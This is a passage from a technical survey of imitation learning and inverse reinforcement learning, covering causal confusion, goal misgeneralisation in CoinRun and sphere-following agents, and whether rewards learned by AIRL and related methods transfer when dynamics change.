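But cloning can do badly when no candidate policy matches the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the squared distance between the distributions of the learner's and the expert's trips. They give cases in which some available policy is close to the expert, but cloning picks one whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to the number of steps. No method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including interactive methods such as DAgger, can avoid this factor in general.

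The recordings contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different estimator keeps the factor constant, but it has to solve a minimax problem that is impractical to compute. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor for a simple class of models. When there are only two actions, an engineer can divide the factor by any fixed number by using more computation.

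A robot may fail to match a person because it sees less or moves differently. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of self-driving cars that cannot recognise hand gestures at a junction and humanoid robots whose joints don't correspond to ours. Such a learner will make some mistakes, and it must interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious.

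That interaction can be impractically slow. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues draw on a 2024 theorem by Jia and others about tasks in which the learner can ask for the exact long-run value of any action under the expert's policy. In some of these tasks, the number of queries needed to find a nearly optimal policy is proportional to the number of candidate policies, which can be as large as 2 to the power of the number of steps, or about 10³⁰ for a 100-step trip.

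They then look for a condition that rules out such cases. At the states in the expert's recordings, they compare the improvement available from the best possible actions with the improvement available from policies the learner can follow. If the gap stays below a constant for every admissible policy and reward, the part of the loss caused by the learner's limitations grows only in proportion to the length of the trip. The condition is hard to check in practice because it must hold for every reward the engineer allows.

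Their algorithm is a form of IRL that saves time by starting practice runs in the middle of a task, usually from states the expert visited. This can go wrong with a limited learner. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point without being able to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend adding starting states from other data, such as mediocre demonstrations on the same kind of robot. In their experiments, performance improved when this data better covered the states that the learner's best achievable policy would visit.

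### The brake light

Some clones fail even though the recordings contain everything they need. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two imaginary cloned drivers. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same view with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded actions well. On the road, the driver that can't see the dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the one that can see it brakes only when the light is already on.

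A policy can match the expert's recorded actions closely by relying on the brake light. Suppose the expert brakes once in a 100-step trip, from step 50 to step 59. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on gets 98 steps right, missing only the step where braking begins and the step just after it ends. When the policy drives the car itself, the light never comes on, so the policy never brakes. Testing it on more recordings would not reveal the problem, because the light and the brake go together in those too.

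De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the policy's inputs. In MountainCar and Hopper, they added it to the numerical inputs, and in the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they showed it as a symbol in the corner of the screen. Policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra input made the policy better at predicting the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations but worse at playing.

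They also reprint results by Wang and others, who compared two networks on a photorealistic driving game. The networks had the same design, but only one received the car's recent path as an input.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
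| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The spread in collisions is wide, but every driving measure points the same way, against the network that predicted the recordings better.

The remedy is to find out which inputs the expert used. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets. De Haan and colleagues train one network on all of them by hiding a random selection of inputs and giving the network a record of which ones remain. They then test some of the sets, either by running the policy with each set and recording the total reward, or by asking the expert about states where the actions of policies with different sets differ most. A linear regression estimates how much each input helps, so they don't have to try every set.

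When de Haan and colleagues let the policies act, the method picked out the correct inputs in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of trial runs. GAIL, which trains a policy to produce behaviour that a classifier cannot tell from the expert's, needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper. Their version that asked the expert also beat DAgger on both tasks with far fewer questions, as DAgger needed hundreds of answers to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

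On the Atari games, asking the expert questions did not help, and only trial runs worked. Trial runs require a reward signal, which an engineer using imitation may not have, and they let bad policies drive. The method also needs inputs that separate the cues. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed several cues, the score after 20 questions to the expert fell from −140 to −165. They acknowledge testing the remedy only in simplified settings.

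### A dispute about the cause

Spencer and colleagues accept that the failure happens but reject the causal explanation. A confounder is a hidden common cause of two things, and in these experiments nothing is hidden from the learner. If someone set the inputs by hand and watched what the expert did, they would see the same relationship as in the recordings. With enough data, some recordings would show a pedestrian in the road, the light off and the driver starting to brake. A flexible enough model would then learn to brake in response to the pedestrian. Spencer and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to covariate shift, made worse by limited data or a limited model. They report that cloning gave reasonable results on de Haan and colleagues' tasks when they used stronger optimisation and different models.

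The disagreement matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If Spencer and colleagues are right, more data and a better model should be enough in principle. But the useful moments are rare, two steps in a hundred in the example above, so the learner could need a great deal of data. Their condition also fails in some cases. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a learner that can reproduce part of its target exactly by copying one of its inputs. This shortcut is then the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data removes it.

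*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both bring back the confounder by treating the road hazard as the hidden common cause of the braking and the light. This fits a hazard that the driver can see and the camera cannot, but it fits less well when the pedestrian is visible in the picture, as in the original illustration.

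Nobody seems to have a general solution. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of the expert's gaze to steer the learner towards the right cues. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* identifies many variants of the problem, including some in current robot policies, and finds that each has needed either its own fix or resource-intensive queries to the expert. None of these fixes has been shown to work on another variant.

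### A guide who goes the wrong way

The false cue a learner follows can also be the expert itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world with obstacles and coloured spheres. The agent had to visit the spheres in an order that changed each episode, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner that knew the order often accompanied the agent, and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route once it was alone.

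The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing reward. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually end with a total of 0 or 1. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to detect that something was wrong.

This agent learned through reinforcement learning, and its reward was correct throughout. It received no reward for following its partner, although a separate part of its training made it predict where the partner was. During training, following the partner led it to the right spheres. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that matched the intended one only in training. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck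 near the top of the map, an ordinary loss of ability that did less harm.

So a learner in apprenticeship learning can come to depend on having a good expert around. The obvious remedy, which Shah and colleagues take from the agent's original developers, is to train the agent with a wider range of partners, including bad ones.

### Moving the coin

The best measurements of how much variety helps come from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Here too, the agent learns by reinforcement from a correct reward, without demonstrations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

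Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and more random levels reduced it further. Without this change, the levels differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the right-hand wall. In a related experiment, an agent had to find a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner of a maze. The agent still used the corner as a cue unless the region was quite large.

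Langosco and colleagues compare this with the ambiguity in IRL. Someone who watched an expert play the training levels could not tell whether the expert wanted the coin or the wall. A few levels with the coin elsewhere would show which. But before the learner has gone wrong, it is hard to know which cue to vary.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to automate this choice. Regret is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. An agent that runs for the wall has high regret on a level with the coin elsewhere, so training that selects high-regret levels will keep using that level. Training for the best average score can give such levels too little weight if they are rare. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret.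 In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random variation of the levels, though they did not always find a policy that minimised the worst expected regret. They also need a generator that can produce levels that expose the wrong goal.

### Asking a mentor for help

If nobody can foresee every change, perhaps the learner can ask for help when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right, then ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

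At first the agent asked for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, and the agent did better with each than with no help. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, although it had never seen one there in training.

Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector, which flags observations unlike those in training. This worked better, especially when its input was the agent's internal features instead of the raw image. But asking at random moments did about as well as the best detector and clearly better than the five uncertainty measures, probably because many of the random requests came early in the level, before the agent had missed the coin.

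To see how much better a rule for requesting help could be, the researchers trained two directly on the test levels, which an engineer could not normally do. The rule that used the raw picture requested help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. It outperformed even the mentor playing alone. The rule that used only the first agent's internal features requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to request help near ledges, where coins often lay. This suggests that the agent's features contain nothing about the coin, which it never needed to detect during training. The uncertainty of such an agent cannot be used to detect that the coin has moved.

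A learner without a mentor could still stop when the dynamics change. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops imitation that can do this, and extends its guarantee to experts that the learner cannot copy exactly. The guarantee weakens as the learner's best available policy becomes more likely to depart from the expert at some point in a trip. This probability rises quickly with the length of the trip. With an independent 1% chance of departure at each step, it reaches 63% after 100 steps.

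## Moved walls and a disabled robot: rewards that depend on the training dynamics

If a robot's learned reward partly credits actions for where they led during training, the robot can plan perfectly and still drive into a dead end after a wall moves.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping starts from a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number. Each step's reward then changes by the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

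r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the depot in metres. The delivery robot then gains 1 for every metre it moves towards the depot and loses 1 for every metre it moves away, so a round trip leaves its total unchanged. On any trip, the additions cancel between steps, leaving only the potential of the last state minus that of the first. The robot does not choose where it starts, and with γ below 1 the last state's term shrinks towards zero as the trip gets longer, so in the long run every policy gains or loses the same amount.

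Fu and colleagues build on a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who proved that shaping never changes the best policy, whatever the potential. They also proved that no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown. Watching an expert in one environment therefore cannot distinguish the true reward from a shaped version of it. A soft-optimal expert's mistakes don't help, because they depend only on differences between action values, and shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s).

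Shaping does no harm while the bonus depends on the state that actually comes next. The trouble starts when the learned reward depends only on the state and the action. If each action has one certain outcome T(s, a), the learner can fit the expert equally well with

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

which has the old dynamics T built into it. If the action later leads somewhere else, the robot still collects the bonus for the old destination.

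### A blocked corridor

Suppose a robot at S can go left into corridor X or right into corridor Y. Both corridors lead to the goal G, where the robot stays. A trip lasts 10 steps, and at each step the robot receives the undiscounted reward of its current state: 0 at S, −1 in X, −3 in Y and 0 at G.

If the robot goes left, it spends one step at S, one in X and eight at G, for a total of −1. Going right gives −3, so the expert goes left.

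The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state. At S, the advantage is 0 for left and −2 for right. Everywhere else it is 0, because there is only one action. If we use these advantages as the reward, left still beats right by the same 2 points, so even a soft-optimal expert would behave identically under either reward. The advantage reward is the true reward after shaping, with each state's potential set to the best total obtainable from it: −1 for S and X, −3 for Y and 0 for G.

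Then builders block the exit from X, and a robot that goes left spends its remaining nine steps there.

| Reward | Left, exit open | Right, exit open | Left, exit blocked | Right, exit blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −3 | −9 | −3 |
| Advantage reward | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

A learner with the advantage reward goes left and gets stuck, even if it has a perfect map of the blockage. Its transfer error is 6, the difference between −3 and −9.

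If the bonus had depended on the actual next state, the robot would have gone right. Each step waiting in X would have earned −1 + Φ(X) − Φ(X) = −1, making left worth −9 and right worth −2.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to strip such credit out of the learned reward. Like GAIL, it trains a policy to fool a classifier, which is called the discriminator. When GAIL succeeds, its discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, which is useless as a reward. AIRL keeps the information by building the policy's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

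D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) ÷ [ exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s) ].

Here D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, π(a | s) is the known probability that the current policy would take that action, and f is the function to learn. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f so that D is high on the expert's steps and low on the policy's.
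3. Give each of the policy's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method.

Once the policy matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere, so exp f must now equal π(a | s), and f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability. At temperature 1, the expert in the corridor example goes left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12, so the learned f is −0.13 for left, −2.13 for right and 0 elsewhere. Apart from the 0.13 subtracted from both actions, this is the advantage reward again, and it would send the robot into the blocked corridor.

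Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The part with h has the form of potential shaping, and g depends only on the present state. Ideally, h absorbs all the shaping and leaves the reward in g, so the engineer can train a new policy on g in the deployment environment. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic and the conditions set out below hold. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best as long as the robot can't change the length of its trip.

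### When a state-only reward transfers

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, for a given true reward and set of dynamics, if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set. They prove two theorems about such rewards.

Transfer is safe if the true reward depends only on the state, the learner finds a state-only reward that explains the expert, and the training dynamics meet what Fu and colleagues call the decomposability condition. The learned reward is then disentangled for all dynamics.

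The condition is that the dynamics are decomposable, which means that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

If two rewards explain the same behaviour, they differ in state s by γf(s′) − f(s) for some function f of the state. Both rewards depend only on s, so this difference must be the same whichever action the robot takes. All the states that can follow s must therefore have the same value of f. Following the links from state to state shows that f is the same everywhere, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

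The other theorem is the converse, that only a state-only reward can be disentangled for all dynamics, which is not quite true as stated. The proof uses a robot that chooses between two buttons. Button a leads to room A, which is worth 1 per visit, and button b leads to room B, which is worth −1. A learner could assign these rewards to the buttons instead of the rooms and behave identically. If someone then swaps the wires, the learner keeps pressing a and visits room B for ever. This example rules out rewards that depend on the action, but not shaping that depends on the actual next state, which by the 1999 theorem leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any wiring.

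### Where the conditions fail

The corridor does not meet the decomposability condition. S leads to both X and Y, which links those two, but no state can lead to both X and G, and nothing leads back to S. Restricting the reward to states is not enough here. With the exit open, a state-only reward of −1 at S, 0 in X, −2 in Y and 0 at G gives −1 for left and −3 for right, the same totals as the true reward. Blocking the exit does not change this reward's totals, so the robot still goes left and gets stuck.

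The missing information is how X compares with G. If the expert had been able to wait in X, the two rewards would have led to different behaviour, since waiting there is penalised by 1 under the true reward and not at all under the other. A soft-optimal expert's rare waits would show which reward was right. Fu and colleagues mention a similar fix. Their condition holds if the robot can get from any state to any other and can stay where it is.

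Ordinary grid maps can fail the condition too. If the squares of a grid are coloured like a chessboard and the robot must move one square at every step, each move changes the colour, so no black square is ever linked to a white one. A learner could then add a bonus to every black square and a matching penalty to every white one without changing any decision. If the robot later gains the ability to wait, it may stay on a black square and collect the bonus indefinitely.

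The proof also has a gap when outcomes are random. It requires all the states that can follow s to have the same value of f, but with random outcomes, only the average value of f has to be the same for each action. For example, suppose a robot has a single action, which moves it to a random state. Every state is linked to every other, so the condition holds, but the robot has no choices to make, so we can't infer anything about the reward from its behaviour.

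Requiring the true reward to depend only on the state is also demanding. A robot carrying soup should avoid braking hard, and one with a small battery should avoid using full power. Both preferences concern actions, so g cannot express them directly.

### The tests

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions, where the expert received a reward of 1 for each action taken from one state. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. A version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage instead. The researchers then changed the dynamics and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward gave optimal performance, while the action-dependent reward did only slightly better than random actions.

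They next used two simulated robots. One was a point moving through a small maze towards a goal. It had to pass a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. The other was the "ant", a four-legged robot that had learned to run forwards. For the test, the researchers shrank and disabled two of its front legs. In each case they learned a reward in the original environment, then used that reward to train a new policy in the changed environment.

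The comparison included GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. GAIL produces no usable reward, so the researchers transferred its trained policy to the new environment unchanged. Scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, reward may depend on actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
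| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy moved across unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL came within 0.4 points of the score Fu and colleagues got with the true reward. The other learned rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked.

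The ant's result is more mixed. With state-only AIRL, the disabled ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the intact ant had run sideways. None of the other imitation methods got it to move forwards. But it scored only 130.3, which is 41% of the 315.5 that the same reinforcement learning algorithm reached with the true reward. The learned reward still favoured the right direction of travel, but it seems to have lost much of the rest of the true reward.

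The state-only restriction lowered AIRL's scores when the environment stayed the same. On the standard running robot HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 when its reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it could not. The expert scored 1,811.2. On the standard ant, the score fell less, from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3. An engineer who expects the environment to stay the same would therefore do better without the restriction.

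### Attempts to repeat the ant result

*f-IRL* (2020) introduces a different IRL method and tests it on the same disabled ant, using Fu and colleagues' code for the environment. The researchers also ran AIRL there but could not reproduce the published score of 130.3, and they quoted that score in their comparison.

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) combined AIRL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience. This version completed the shifted maze, though its performance varied widely between runs. It failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suggests that the exact proportions of the ant's legs may have suited the original AIRL, and does not conclude that the task is impossible for the new version.

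Arnob also trained SAC on the disabled ant with the true reward, and it scored 1,089 on average. If the two papers score the ant in the same way, Fu and colleagues' 315.5 was limited by their reinforcement learning algorithm, not by the ant's disability. AIRL's 130.3 would then be about 12% of what the disabled ant can achieve.

*oIRL* (2020) also reports low scores for AIRL on ants with altered legs. AIRL scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, compared with 335.4 for training on the true reward, and −11.6 compared with 142.9 on an ant with legs twice the normal length. These scores are weak evidence about whether rewards transfer, because the researchers moved AIRL's trained policy to the new body without retraining it on the learned reward.

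### Rewards that may depend on actions

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, object that many tasks do not have a state-only reward. Their method, DARL, lets the reward depend on actions but tries to keep information about the dynamics out of the discriminator's input. One neural network encodes the state, another encodes the action, and the discriminator receives only these codes. During training, the method minimizes the information the codes carry about the next state, which should make it hard to build the old destinations into the reward.

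DARL also addresses a problem unrelated to the dynamics. The discriminator trains against a policy that keeps improving, so late in training it sees few examples of bad behaviour. Luo and colleagues trained GAIL on HalfCheetah and found that the final discriminator gave higher rewards to poor runs than to good ones. Such a reward misleads a new policy from the start of its training. Fu and colleagues had also noticed this kind of forgetting and reduced it by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. DARL instead saves a copy of the discriminator every five rounds and averages the rewards from all the copies.

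Luo and colleagues tested the method by varying the strength of gravity. They drew 20 values between 5.3 and 18 metres per second squared (Earth's is 9.8) and picked one at random for each run. They then trained policies on each learned reward. They measured the reward's consistency, meaning how often it matched the true reward on whether an update had made the policy better or worse; guessing would score about 0.5.

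| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, with actions | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Policies trained on DARL's reward did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, while the other adversarial methods failed to learn. State-only AIRL's consistency was close to chance on three robots and well below chance on HalfCheetah. This is much worse than expected from its score in the shifted maze, although forgetting may explain part of the difference.

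DARL depends heavily on how strongly the engineer pushes the codes to drop information about the next state. If the push is too weak, the old dynamics remain in the reward, and with no push at all the method learned nothing under changed gravity. If the push is too strong, the codes lose information that the reward needs. The engineer would have to choose the strength without knowing the true reward. Changing gravity leaves every leg working and every route open, so it is probably a milder test than a moved wall.

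DARL would not solve the blocked corridor either. Hiding the next state would stop the learner from assigning reward to the action "left" itself, but the learner could still infer the state-only reward that makes X as good as G.

### An argument from random matrices

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL. They consider the decomposability condition too restrictive and hard to check, and propose replacing it with a condition on a matrix P. Each entry of P is the probability that an expert following the best policy moves from one state to another in one step. The new condition is that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. This means that all but one of the rows of P − I are linearly independent.

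An engineer usually doesn't know P, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as random. They assume that from each state, every possible set of next-state probabilities is equally likely. They prove that a large random matrix of this kind meets the condition with high probability, and confirm this in simulations with 900 and 2,500 states. They conclude that AIRL's conditions for transfer hold naturally and that its poor results must have another cause.

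The corridor is a counterexample. The expert moves from S to X and from X or Y to G, then stays at G. With four states, P − I has three independent rows, as the condition requires. Yet the state-only reward that makes X as good as G explains the expert's behavior perfectly and fails once the exit closes. The error is in the proof, which sets one side of an equation to zero and then solves for f. That side is the difference between the learned reward and the true one, which the theorem is supposed to determine.

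The rank condition is also easy to meet for reasons unrelated to the reward. It holds whenever the expert's policy eventually leads from every starting point into the same group of states, as it does in most tasks with a single goal. The assumption about random matrices is equally permissive because it lets the robot jump from any state to any other in one step, which already satisfies Fu and colleagues' linking condition. A robot on a street map, by contrast, can reach only a few neighbouring squares. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to maps with some known obstacles, but acknowledge that the theory covers only a limited number of these.

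Their practical advice is better supported. They argue that the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL affects how well the reward transfers. An algorithm that learns only from its current policy's behaviour, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), should give a steadier reward. SAC reuses old experience, which makes its updates noisier, but SAC is efficient once the reward is fixed. They therefore use PPO to learn the reward in the original environment and SAC to train the new policy in the changed one.

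They tested this on three maze changes and two changes to the ant, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. With five runs per test, the combination came close to SAC trained on the true reward in all five tests. Versions that used SAC to learn the reward did badly, which fits Arnob's failure on the disabled ant. Using PPO for both stages worked well only when the maze changed from one simple layout to its mirror image.

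This is the best evidence so far that a reward learned by AIRL can carry over to a damaged body, but it is less clear that the state-only reward explains the transfer. In the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe, SAC receives the discriminator's full output, f − log π, which includes the shaping term as well as g.

No algorithm can identify the true reward from the corridor recordings alone, because the expert behaves identically there under the true reward and its rivals. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the same expert's behaviour in a second environment.

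## One expert watched in two environments: when the reward is determined

Suppose we keep watching the corridor expert after builders block the exit from X. At temperature 1, an expert with the true reward goes right on more than 99 trips in 100, while an expert with the advantage reward would still go right on only 12 in 100. We can therefore reject the advantage reward after watching a few trips. The same observations also rule out the state-only reward that makes X as good as G.

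A second environment may settle the whole reward or only part of it, depending on how it differs from the first.

### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues work out exactly what one environment leaves open. Suppose we know a soft-optimal expert's policy perfectly, along with the dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature λ. We can then give each state any value v(s) we like, and exactly one reward will produce both the policy and those values:

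r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. On a map with 100 squares and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The action probabilities in each square add up to 1, so the policy gives only 300 independent numbers, which leaves one free number per square. These free numbers are the potential shaping of the corridor example. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues.

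A learner with data from a single environment has to set the free numbers by convention. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. Another convention is to set every v(s) to zero, which treats the expert as caring only about the immediate payoff of each action. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly do this. Either convention can mislead the learner in a new environment if the true reward doesn't follow it.

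With a second environment, the formula must give the same reward for both of the expert's policies. This gives one equation for every state and action, with the state values in the two environments as unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. If the equations have no solution, the expert was not pursuing the same reward in both environments.

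Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "differ enough" into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, write the matrices I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. The stack has two columns per state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

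rank = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. The rank counts the independent equations, and one unknown always remains because of the constant.

Randomly generated environments easily pass the rank test. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. A 100-square grid also passed when the probability of a move going astray differed between the two versions. The corridor fails because, with a discount factor in place of the ten-step limit, its open and blocked versions together have rank 5 and the test requires 7. Watching the expert in both versions determines how X compares with G but leaves Y and S undetermined.

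### Two streets

A smaller example shows what happens when the environments differ only slightly. A robot can be in street A or street B, and its operator can tell it to stay or switch. Staying always works in both environments. Switching always works in the first, but in the second it fails with probability d and leaves the robot where it was. The true reward is 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A, with γ = 0.9 and temperature 1.

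In the first environment, being in B is worth exactly 1 more than being in A, because the robot can reach either street next, wherever it is. In A, the logarithm of the odds of switching (the log-odds) is therefore 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the expert switches with probability 0.71.

A different reward produces the same behaviour. It assigns 0.9 to the command that should end in B ("switch" in A and "stay" in B) and zero to being in B. The two streets are then equally valuable, and the log-odds are again 0.9.

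Now let d = 0.5. Under the rival reward the log-odds remain 0.9, because the expert is rewarded for the command whether or not it works. Under the true reward, B is worth 1.82 more than A, but switching succeeds only half the time, so the log-odds are 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.82 = 0.82. The expert's behaviour differs between the two rewards, though only slightly.

To infer the reward without knowing it in advance, we need two measurements. Let m be the fall in the log-odds of switching out of A between the first environment and the second. Let n be the fall in log π(stay | B) − log π(stay | A). If the value gap between the streets is G in the first environment and G′ in the second, the formula for the reward gives

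m = γG − γ(1 − d)G′ and n = (1 − γ)(G′ − G).

Solving for the second gap,

G′ = [ m/γ + n/(1 − γ) ] ÷ d.

Any d above 0 therefore determines the gap, which determines the reward up to a constant. But dividing by d magnifies errors. An error of e in m becomes an error of e/(γd) in the gap, and an error of e in n becomes e/((1 − γ)d), which is nine times as large when γ = 0.9.

| Failure probability d | True value of m | Error in the gap if m is off by 0.01 | Error in the gap if n is off by 0.01 |
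|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.022 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 1.1 | 10 |

At d = 0.01 the true gap is about 1, so an error of 0.01 in m alone could lead the learner to conclude that A is the better street. Even reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes about 49,000 recorded choices in street A when the log-odds are 0.9.

Rolland and colleagues warn that tiny errors in estimated transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank, and they give a safety margin that guarantees the true environments pass the rank test. For the two streets, this margin allows an error of about 0.02 in each transition matrix at d = 0.5, but only about 0.0004 at d = 0.01. Cao and colleagues had already noted that their result's stability depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how little the equations magnify errors.

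### The same streets with a less patient expert

The second environment can also have the same dynamics as the first and a different discount factor. Suppose the expert in the first environment becomes less patient, and γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Under the true reward, the log-odds of switching out of A fall from 0.9 to 0.5, because the benefit of B arrives one step later. Under the rival reward, they stay at 0.9. This difference of 0.4 between the two rewards is about five times the difference when half the switches fail.

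Rolland and colleagues also give a test for this case. It subtracts each action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacks the differences into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if that matrix has rank |S| − 1. The two streets pass this test, but in the corridor the expert has a choice only at S, so the matrix has rank 1 instead of the required 3. On a grid with 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward by varying only the discount factor.

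This would be hard to arrange with a person, because an engineer cannot set someone's patience and would have to know how patient they were in both sets of recordings.

### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the rank test is only pass/fail. They construct a pair of environments that passes the test but still permits a disastrous reward.

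Their example has two states and two actions, and the true reward is 1 in one of the states. In the first environment, the actions have no effect on the robot's movement. In the second, they have a slight effect, of size β, in one state only. The expert's choices are close to random in both, so reversing the sign of the true reward gives a reward that fits them almost as well as the true one. The two environments together pass the rank test for any β above 0. In a third environment, where the choice of action matters, a learner with the reversed reward has a transfer error of about 4.81, compared with a maximum possible total of 10 for the true reward.

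Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use an angle to measure how well two environments determine the reward, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. Each possible reward is a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair. The rewards that fit an expert in one environment form a flat surface through the true reward, and a second environment gives another. A small error in either surface barely moves their intersection if they cross steeply, but moves it a long way if they are nearly parallel.

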